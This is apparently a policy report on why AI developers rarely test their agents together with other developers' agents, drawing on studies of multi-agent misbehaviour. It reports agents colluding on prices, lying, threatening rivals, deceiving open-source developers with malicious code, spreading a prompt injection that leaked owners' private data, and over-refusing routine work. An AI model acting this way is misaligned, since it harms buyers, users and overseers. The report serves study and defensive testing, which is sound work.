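When a developer decides whether to release a model, some of the agents that model will interact with don't exist yet. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on July 24, 2026. If it had tested Opus 5 against an OpenAI model then, it would probably have used GPT-5.6 Sol, which obeyed the messages on OpenAI's board in 52% of runs. Six weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which obeyed none of them. A joint test in July could therefore have given quite a wrong picture of how Opus 5 interacts with OpenAI's agents in September.

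Older models also become unavailable. DRACO, a research benchmark in the Opus 5 card, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade the answers. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own instead. The benchmark's creators report that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with theirs. If a test used another developer's model as a participant rather than just a grader, the model's withdrawal would make the original test impossible to repeat.

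The number of pairings also grows quickly. If six developers each have three current models, there are 135 pairs of models from different developers, and each new model adds 15 more. Varying the scaffold, the instructions or the size of the group adds still more combinations to test. A developer with a launch date has good reason to spend its time on the model it is about to release.

### Limited access and unknown deployments

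A developer can fully examine only its own models. OpenAI could compare how often GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra thought about contacting other agents because it could read their reasoning. Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception at OpenAI's invitation, had to use the older GPT-5.5 for one of its comparisons because it couldn't see Sol's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that even summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long test runs. A competitor with an ordinary customer account is unlikely to see more than these testers did.

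Developers routinely compare their models with competitors' models by having each model do the same task separately. The Opus 5 card, for example, includes scores that the creator of a chart-reading test had published for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such a comparison doesn't require access to the other model's reasoning, and it doesn't show what would happen if the two models had to share a task.

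Deployers, rather than developers, decide which agents interact. When Anthropic releases a model, it doesn't know which customers will use it to buy parts, what limits they will set or which agents their suppliers will use. It could learn some of this from records of real use, and OpenAI already has a method that relies on such records. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn from each conversation and had Astra generate a new one, with another model simulating the tools.

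This worked well enough to predict fewer serious problems from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. When a judging model was asked to pick the real run from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer could use the same method on conversations between its agents and other companies' agents. But replaying one turn doesn't show how the other agent would have reacted. To find out, the developer would have to run or simulate that agent.

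### Who would pay

Even if these practical problems went away, each developer would have reason to let somebody else pay for a joint test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs 10 and would prevent losses of 36. Six developers would each bear 3 of those losses, and the other 18 would fall on deployers, their customers and bystanders. A developer that paid for the test alone would spend 10 to save 3, so it wouldn't run the test. If all six split the cost equally, each would spend about 1.67 to save 3.

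But a developer that refuses to contribute still saves 3 if the others go ahead. If five developers pay, each spends 2, and if four pay, each spends 2.50, so the test is still worth it for them. If only three paid, each would spend 3.33 to save 3, so the test wouldn't happen. Up to two developers can therefore benefit without paying, and each of the six would prefer to be one of them.

If the test costs 20, it would be well worth doing, because it would prevent losses of 36. But the six developers would save only 18 between them, so they would turn it down even if they cooperated perfectly and shared the cost. Someone representing the deployers and the public would have to contribute or make the test compulsory.

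The real figures are unknown. A developer with a very large market share might bear enough of the losses to pay for a test alone; in the first example, anything above 10 would be enough. Developers also consider more than their direct losses. Anthropic, for example, published its unflattering experiments with groups of Claude agents, although its competitors can now learn from them for free. But a joint test might show that a developer's own agent starts the fights or is the easiest to cheat, which would make the developer less willing to pay even its share.

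### What the law requires

Governments could change these incentives by requiring joint tests. The rules that Anthropic names in the Opus 5 card include the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Both put duties on a developer for its own model.

The EU Code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to covering interaction. It lists tendencies that can make a model a source of large-scale risk, including colluding with other AI systems and miscoordination or conflict with them. So a developer that signs the Code can't claim that these problems are outside its responsibility. But the list is meant to help developers identify risks, and it doesn't prescribe a test for each item. The four risks that every signatory has to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks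 and harmful manipulation. A developer could plausibly meet its duties by testing groups of its own agents.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. One clause excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. This implies that a disaster could count even if another company's agent was involved, as long as the developer's model contributed materially. But the law doesn't require the developer to test its model with that agent.

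SB 53 also covers only a narrow range of harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Price collusion would normally fall outside this definition, however much it cost buyers. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and also places its duties on the developer of each model.

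A developer can probably comply with all three without testing its model with another developer's, though none of this stops it from joining a cross-developer test.

### Could copies of a developer's own model stand in?

Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents are the best argument that a developer can find problems between agents without its competitors' models. Using only Claude, Anthropic found price collusion, sabotage, overloaded systems and groups that voted for the worse option. Some of these problems probably have little to do with who trained the agents. For example, any agents that keep requesting a place on a busy system can overload it.

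Tests with copies are also practical, because the developer can read every agent's reasoning, choose the exact version and repeat the run as often as it likes. Many real groups consist of copies, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a test with copies represents such groups directly.

But results for two groups of copies can't be combined to predict how a mixed group will behave. Suppose one developer's self-driving cars always pull left to clear the road for an ambulance, and another's always pull right. Each developer tests its cars only with copies, so neither sees a blocked road, but when one car from each developer meets the ambulance, they block it every time.

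Mixed groups can also do better than copies of one model. A group with agents from several developers might have clashed less than the Claude agents that picked identical names for their code branches. So a developer that tests only with copies doesn't know whether its results are too pessimistic or too optimistic. It can't correct them just by adding a safety margin, as it could if mixed groups were always somewhat worse.

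OpenAI's message-board test suggests how much the choice of partner could matter. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same developer and the same generation. They communicated with the board about equally often, but Sol did what the messages urged in 11% of runs and Astra in none. An agent that passes on a bad instruction would therefore do more damage in a group of Sol agents than in a group of Astra agents. Models from different developers could easily differ more than these two do, although the test doesn't measure that.

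A developer could also have one model play the part of a stranger's agent, and a simulated counterparty like this can bring out quite elaborate social behaviour. For the Astra card, AISI ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which other language models simulated the results of all Astra's actions, including its dealings with people online. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive open-source developers, or won their trust with useful contributions before offering them malicious code.

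The agent being tested may also notice that the other party is simulated. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected what Astra did. If the simulated party is supposed to be a competitor's agent, the model playing it also has to guess how that agent would behave. If it guesses wrong, the developer has tested its agent against behavior that the competitor's real agent wouldn't show.

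A better substitute is to test the agent with partners that differ from it. A developer can mix its newest model with its older and smaller ones, as Anthropic did when Opus 4.5 directed other Claude models. It can also download open-weight models, which other developers have released for anyone to run, and read their reasoning as easily as its own models'. If the agent behaves much the same with five very different partners, it is less likely to behave unexpectedly with a sixth. The developer can't rely on copies if the agent's behavior changes with every partner, and would need to test it with the actual models it will meet.

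## What is known about groups of agents from different developers

If an agent behaved the same way with every partner, its developer could learn everything necessary by testing it with copies of itself. There are reasonable arguments both that a group of agents from different developers should be safer than a group of copies and that it should be more dangerous.

The main safety argument for mixing models is that different models are less likely to make the same mistake together, so one agent can catch what another misses. Anderson therefore thinks developers should always monitor agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family, which he says is less common. Mixing should also make it harder for sellers' agents to collude without communicating, because they have to arrive at the same high price and predict how the others will react to a price cut, and both are easier for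 copies of the same model.

On the other hand, agents from different developers may misread each other's habits, and a shrewd agent may exploit a more trusting one. An attacker also needs only one badly protected agent to pass an instruction on to the rest of the group.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of harm. The clearest evidence is on price collusion, where researchers have tested same-model and mixed-model groups under the same conditions.

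### Price collusion with and without mixing

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four developers in charge of competing sellers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee used each developer's cheapest model and turned its reasoning down as far as possible. Every market had four sellers. In each round, an agent saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and short notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or undercutting. The agents couldn't message each other.

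Lee tried 11 line-ups: four copies of each model, two copies each of every pair of models, and one seller on each of the four models. Each line-up played 20 games of 200 rounds. Lee measured collusion over the last 50 rounds with an index based on profit:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

Here *π* is the average seller's profit per round, *π*ᴺ is the profit if all sellers compete (0.08) and *π*ᴹ is the profit if they act as a single monopolist (0.20). An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. Each unit costs the seller 1.00, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

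| Sellers | Collusion index | Average index of the same models with copies | Average price | Games that settled on stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
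| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index can also be low when prices are so high that customers stop buying, because profit falls. Four GPT sellers have the lowest index in the table, but their average price was well above what a monopolist would charge.

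The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). But results varied widely between line-ups. Markets of four DeepSeek sellers ended up close to competition in half of their games. When two DeepSeek sellers faced two Gemini sellers, that happened in only one game out of 20, and the DeepSeek sellers' own index was 0.87 instead of 0.24. A developer that had tested the DeepSeek model only with copies would have badly underestimated how much buyers might pay when it competes with Gemini. By contrast, markets of Claude copies colluded far more than markets that Claude shared with DeepSeek.

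Lee traces much of this to the opening prices. Gemini started at 3.00 in every game and Claude at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, so market prices tended to stay near the level they had reached by then. Gemini settled at a higher price than Claude, and its partners often settled there too.

A developer could discover part of this by testing its agent alone. An agent chooses its first price before it has seen anyone else's, so a single-agent test would show that Gemini opens at 3.00, but not where the price ends up. Markets with Gemini averaged 1.82 when the partner was DeepSeek, 2.08 when it was Claude, and 2.29 when all the sellers were copies of Gemini.

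The market with all four models is the best evidence for the benefits of diversity. Half of its games ended close to competition, and its average price was the lowest in the experiment. Mixing only two models had no comparable effect. The six two-model line-ups have an average index of 0.36, hardly below the 0.40 for copies of a single model. Collusion may break down only when sellers are very different. But Lee tested only one line-up with more than two models, and it included GPT, which unsettled every market it joined, so GPT's presence could also explain the result. Testing a market with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek but not GPT would help to separate the two explanations.

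The results for individual line-ups are also uncertain. Lee's main statistical test finds no significant effect for any of the seven mixed line-ups after correcting for the number of comparisons. The four-model market is barely significant on a second test (*p* = 0.049). Lee ran the games in two batches on consecutive days, and pairing Gemini with GPT appeared to reduce collusion in the first batch and increase it in the second. The evidence that Gemini raises collusion therefore comes mainly from its pairings with Claude and DeepSeek. Newer or larger models may also behave differently.

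### Who gains and who loses in a mixed market

The same experiment gives some support to the worry about the weakest member. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 games without GPT, but in only 11 of the 100 games with it. Mixing models wasn't the cause, because the other three settled about as often in mixed pairs (50 of 60 games) as with copies of themselves (52 of 60). GPT kept moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices and the rivals responded, which usually kept prices from settling.

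This instability mostly hurt the sellers. Buyers did fairly well when GPT shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, because prices there averaged 1.55. They did far worse in the stable markets that Gemini shared with Claude, about as badly as under a monopoly. So a tester who compared the mixed line-ups only on stability would have preferred the one that was worst for buyers.

The mixed markets also produced something like exploitation. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and took many of Gemini's customers. DeepSeek earned more in 14 games and Gemini in only one. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded by cutting its own price in the next round only 22% of the time.

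Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The order changed slightly in the four-model market, where Claude finished just ahead of DeepSeek. All four models came from the cheapest tier, so these differences may have more to do with pricing habits than with strategic skill. Either way, a firm could lose money because its agent has a habit that a competitor's agent happens to profit from, and testing the agent against copies of itself wouldn't reveal this.

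According to Lee's summary, an earlier experiment also found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents decide how much of several products to sell. They tested three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could collude by dividing the market, each leaving some products to the other.

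Enforcement made a much bigger difference. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a system that detected signs of collusion and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written ban in the agents' instructions had no reliable effect. These figures combine the same-model and mixed pairs, but they suggest that a market operator shouldn't rely on a variety of models as a substitute for enforcement.

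### When the deployers differ but the model doesn't

Agents can also differ because their deployers give them different instructions. Economists expect such differences to affect collusion, because a seller keeps its price high only if it gives enough weight to future profits.

Suppose that the sellers keep the monopoly price until someone cuts, after which they all charge the competitive price forever. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.20 a round while everyone holds. If it cuts to 1.50, it earns 0.34 in that round and 0.08 in every later one. Let *δ* be how much it values a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. The cut doesn't pay if

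0.20 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which works out at *δ* ≥ 0.54. Every seller has to be at least this patient, so a single impatient one can break up the arrangement. Sellers that can't see each other's prices need even more patience, because a cut may go unnoticed and unpunished.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions with agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents pushed prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about the short term, to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices, and to between 2% and 8% when the language model was paired with a much simpler learning algorithm.

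Model size made hardly any difference. When a version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, it raised prices by 21%, and the smaller version followed its lead. Unequal ability therefore doesn't necessarily cause misunderstanding between agents, and in this case the problem was that they cooperated.

Keppo and colleagues' main experiments didn't mix developers, so they can't show how Claude and Gemini agents interact. They do suggest that the number of developers is a poor measure of diversity, because two firms that run the same model with different goals and data may collude less than two firms that run different models with the same instructions. Lee gave every seller the same instructions and data, which isolates the effect of the model but probably makes the sellers more alike than real competitors would be.

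### Cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

Lee's agents could influence each other only through prices. Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated vending-machine market, allows many more kinds of misconduct. Claude models there lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to refund customers, according to Anderson. All of this stopped with Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic left out its business training and its training against hostile agents.

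Anderson doesn't say which models ran the rival businesses, and he compares Claude models with and without the training, so the comparison can't show whether Claude behaves worse with copies of itself or with other models. Anthropic left out both kinds of training together, so the comparison also doesn't show which kind was responsible, or whether the two were harmful only in combination.

The change shows how quickly a result about a particular partner can go out of date. A developer that tested its agent against an earlier Claude might have prepared it for threats and offers to join a cartel, then found that Opus 4.8 made neither. Lee's finding that Claude colludes readily is also about one model, Haiku 4.5, and applying it to Opus 4.8 without another test would be a mistake.

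### How malicious instructions spread

For attacks that pass from agent to agent, the effect of mixing models from different developers should depend on how many agents refuse and how many others each infected agent contacts. Suppose a third of the agents in a group run on models that refuse a malicious instruction, and the rest obey it and pass it to one other agent chosen at random. The chance that the first six agents it reaches all obey is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, compared with 100% in a group where every agent obeys.

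A few well-protected models can stop an instruction that passes along a chain, but if the instruction tells each agent to contact five others, a third of agents refusing is far too few. The infection grows at first as long as more than one of those five obeys on average, so more than 80% of agents have to refuse before it dies out.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a real attack of the first kind, which testers carried out on an internal platform. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, used the platform to post on forums, send messages, pay each other and trade goods. The testers sent one agent a message disguised as a game, with instructions to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and pass the instructions to another agent.

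All six agents in the test group complied. They kept circulating the message for over 12 minutes, making more than 100 model calls at their owners' expense, and stopped only when they reached limits on how much they could do.

All the models that Microsoft names (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several in the GPT-5 class) came from OpenAI. The network therefore mixed versions but not developers, and Microsoft doesn't compare it with a network of copies of one model. It isn't known whether another developer's model would have broken the chain, but it seems plausible given how much models differ in their response to harmful messages. In OpenAI's message-board test, GPT-6 Sol sometimes obeyed such messages and GPT-6 Astra never did.

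Another of Microsoft's attacks shows why a well-protected agent might still be at risk in a mixed group. The attacker told one agent to act as a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and ask about its setup. The first agent turned this into a friendly questionnaire. The second then disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first passed everything back. Nothing in the request that reached the second agent connected it to the attacker. An attacker could use an easily fooled agent in the same way to reach a model that is harder to fool, because the request would appear to be a polite question from a colleague.

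The agents on Microsoft's platform also behaved less uniformly than one might expect from a single developer's models. In one attack, testers manipulated an agent into accusing another of suspicious behaviour. Forty-two agents joined in with 299 comments, and some invented evidence. One agent called this a "vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. In another case, an agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft thinks the agents' accumulated experience partly explains this caution. Agents from one developer can evidently become different through experience, though a few of them were enough to change how the others behaved.

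Microsoft had seen similar dynamics in its earlier Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation of markets run by agents. The agents shared information and coordinated quickly, and failures spread just as quickly. This fits the concern about contagion, but Microsoft didn't say in its later summary whether the mix of models affected how failures spread.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) included models from two developers but provides little evidence about mixed groups. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents had their own computers, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi agents were on one Discord server and the Claude agents on another, so agents mostly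 interacted with others running the same model.

Many of the worst failures involved only one agent and a person. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The same agent took someone for its owner because they used the owner's name in a new private channel, and it deleted its own memory files at their request. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number but then disclosed the whole email that contained it. A single-agent test could find all three failures.

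Shapira and colleagues also describe several cases that did depend on another agent. In each of the following, the agents ran on the same model:

- **A loop:** two Kimi agents, told to reply to each other's messages, kept going for about an hour and set up automatic tasks to continue.
- **A hijacked rulebook:** a researcher persuaded a Kimi agent to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. The agent sent the link to another agent without being asked, and tried to trick a third into shutting down.
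- **A false check:** two Claude agents received an email saying that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. They asked the owner's Discord account whether this was true, and then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation.
- **A warning:** one Claude agent refused a researcher's request to move a file and the other complied. The first then warned the second, which promised to be more careful.

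Using different models doesn't remove a common point of failure in the systems around them. In the false check, both copies of the model relied on the same Discord account, and a GPT agent that relied on it could have made the same mistake. The copies' shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence for mixing models than it appears.

The warning is evidence against the simplest version of the argument for diversity, because two copies gave different answers to the same request and one caught the other's mistake. It isn't clear how long the warning's effect lasted, because Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in the second agent's memory files.

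The researchers were looking for examples of what can go wrong and didn't estimate how often it does. These cases therefore don't show that Kimi agents are riskier than Claude agents, or that either would do better in a group of agents from different developers.

### The AI Village

In the AI Village, agents from different developers work together on shared goals such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, a project that tracks AI capabilities, started the Village with four agents. It now has 27, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They work eight hours a day and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes what she saw there in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

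One incident comes close to the predicted misunderstanding between unfamiliar agents. The agents were building a game together, and each day some of them were secretly assigned to sabotage it by hiding a reference to an egg in the code. DeepSeek turned the uneven indentation in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs, which it took as a possible hidden message about eggs. There was no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

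The two models' different coding styles may not explain this. The game gave every agent a reason to be suspicious, and there was no second Village of DeepSeek copies for comparison, so a DeepSeek agent might have found the same message in another DeepSeek agent's code.

Other incidents cast doubt on whether different models will catch each other's mistakes. When Claude Opus 4 suggested a worldwide art project, Gemini 2.5 proposed a scavenger hunt instead, and OpenAI's o3 began designing a flowchart for it. Within five minutes, the agents had added time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones, all while praising each other's ideas. Models from three developers shared a tendency to make plans too elaborate. Anderson points out that how correlated failures are across models depends on their causes. Developers who train their models in similar ways may create similar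 faults.

Errors also grew as the group repeated them. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a tool to check whether people qualified for benefits. They received a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International, which they recorded as a sign of approval. By the end of the project, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

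A group of agents may disregard a member that points out an error. In the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs to prove it. Sonnet denied it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. Similarly, in Anthropic's hidden-information votes, groups of Claude agents often chose wrongly even though they held the decisive facts. Adding another developer's model would increase the chance that an agent spots an error, but it wouldn't guarantee that the others accept the correction.

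Kozobarich chose these stories because they were revealing, so they can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong in the Village. They show that a mixed group can adopt a false belief and build on it, but not whether a group of copies of one model would have held that belief for more or less time.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit but restricted to AI agents, might be the largest mixed group. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. It would be a very large natural experiment if most of them were active and acting on their own.

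But a registration doesn't show how active an agent is, which model it runs on or who decided what it should post. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents published an account of its first week on Moltbook on its own initiative, naming six researchers without their consent. A researcher posing as its owner later told it to get other agents to post false accusations there. Both kinds of post would look to a reader like an agent's work, although a person was behind the second.

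This makes it hard to use Moltbook as evidence for either expectation. If agents on the site start repeating the same claim, they may have influenced each other, they may share a model that tends to make such claims, or their owners may have given them similar instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know each agent's model and instructions, and which posts it had read before writing its own.

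## What stands in the way of testing different developers' agents together

In a planned test, researchers could choose the models and record every message, which they couldn't do on Moltbook. But many of the most useful tests would need the developers' help, and the nearest precedent for such help is a 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

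In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
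| Subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safety training), made-up facts, scheming |
| Main findings | o3 and o4-mini did as well as Claude or better overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with harmful requests | Claude handled conflicting instructions well, resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in the tests for made-up facts |

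Each company used the other's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of its own filters so they wouldn't interfere with the other's tests.

Anthropic couldn't include o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, in the exchange because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's testing software best supports. Anthropic also had to drop any test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company tested the other's products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which can add instructions and filters to the models.

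In Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, Claude acted as the examiner, and nobody scored what the two models did together. A version of Claude Opus 4, instructed to probe the OpenAI model, invented situations and played the user in them. A Claude model then scored how the OpenAI model had behaved. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

This design can attribute behavior to one model when both produced it. In very long conversations, Claude 4 models sometimes drift into intense gratitude and quasi-spiritual language. Bowman and colleagues saw the same in OpenAI's models, though less often, and quote a mystical poem by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was talking to Claude, which may have led it into that language. Repeating the conversations with a GPT model as the examiner would help show which model the behavior came from.

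The companies differed on how practical such exchanges are. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and thought standard testing software would make them even easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination takes a lot of organising. They expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing and thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

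### Plans for a second exchange

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped that the exchange would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have repeated it. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a second agreement.

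*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a binding contract that the two companies were reportedly still negotiating. Each would give the other API access to its commercial models, and neither would keep the data from its tests. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a summary of other people's reporting.

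That month, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026), Elon Musk proposed a broader exchange in which his company (the developer of Grok), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers would run their safety tests on each other's models.

These proposals would have given each model more examiners without testing how the models behave together. The reported ban on keeping data would also be a problem for a joint test. If Anthropic had to delete everything a GPT agent wrote, the rest of the transcript wouldn't show what the Claude agent had been responding to.

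### Access to unreleased models, reasoning and filters

A joint test can affect a release decision only if it includes a model that isn't yet public. Developers don't always let even a government institute see such models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that neither company would let the UK's AISI test its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

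OpenAI has since given other outsiders much deeper access. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI may share source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what an assessment needs. Apollo will see some models before they are public, so OpenAI can evidently share an unreleased model when it has good reason to. IT Pro attributes the decision to political pressure. But these firms will assess OpenAI's models without other developers' models. A joint test before release would need at least two developers to grant such access at the same time, or a government to require it.

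Hidden reasoning is a problem even with public models. If two sellers' agents both hold their price at $12, their reasoning may show whether each expects the other to punish a price cut or just considers $12 fair, but an outsider who sees only the prices has to guess. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its model's reasoning could search it privately and answer specific questions about it, though the other participants would have to trust the answers.

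Filters can cut a test short. Suppose a filter blocks one message in a hundred, and each block ends the run. A test of ten messages would finish about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a negotiation of 200 messages would finish about 13% of the time. The runs that finish are probably also less harmful than the blocked ones, because a filter is more likely to stop agents that discuss something harmful.

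Testers should record a model's own refusals because they are part of its behaviour, but refusals can leave little else to observe. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, o3 was supposed to work as a cybersecurity assistant but refused even routine requests, such as reviewing a document. If other agents had depended on it, the whole group would have stalled. Each developer can relax the filters only on its own model, so one developer that declines to do so can spoil a test for the rest.

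### Terms of service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. OpenAI's terms of use restrict using outputs to develop a competing model. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict building a competing product as well as training a competing model, and Google's terms for the Gemini API rule out developing competing models.

These clauses shouldn't be a problem for a university that puts Claude and Gemini agents in a simulated market, because it isn't building a competitor. They are harder for a developer to work around. If Anthropic found that Claude colludes with Gemini, an obvious remedy would be to train Claude on transcripts of the two models together. But half of each transcript is Gemini's output, and Google might object to Anthropic training a competing model on it.

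Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute over a similar issue in 2025. iAfrica reports that shortly after the exchange, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Anthropic told *Wired* at the time that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute therefore didn't end safety testing, but it shows how easily a competitor's access can lead to conflict.

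Companies can use a specific contract to settle questions that their general terms leave unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. By December, the two companies had agreed on stronger protections for the models and their outputs, and OpenAI kept supplying them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. A joint testing contract could similarly specify which transcripts each developer may keep and whether it may train on them.

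Independent researchers risk having their accounts suspended, because a safety test may need to provoke conduct that a developer's usage rules forbid, such as fraud. Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and would also protect their accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

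One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or set up an independent appeals process for suspended accounts.

Developers could adopt both protections without new legislation, but a test with four developers' models is protected only if all four adopt them, because the test stops if any one developer suspends the tester's account. A safe harbour also wouldn't permit automated use of consumer products, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their consumer terms, or provide access to anything that isn't already public.

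### Competition law

American competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that restrain trade, such as fixing prices. Courts automatically treat the plainest cases as illegal. For most other cooperation, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. A test that measures how rivals' agents behave together doesn't limit what anyone sells, so it should be fairly easy to defend.

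Official guidance on cybersecurity supports this view. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats with little legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts this with sharing information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Most results of a joint test would be technical. But testing purchasing agents with deployers' real price limits would reveal commercial secrets, so the testers should use invented figures.

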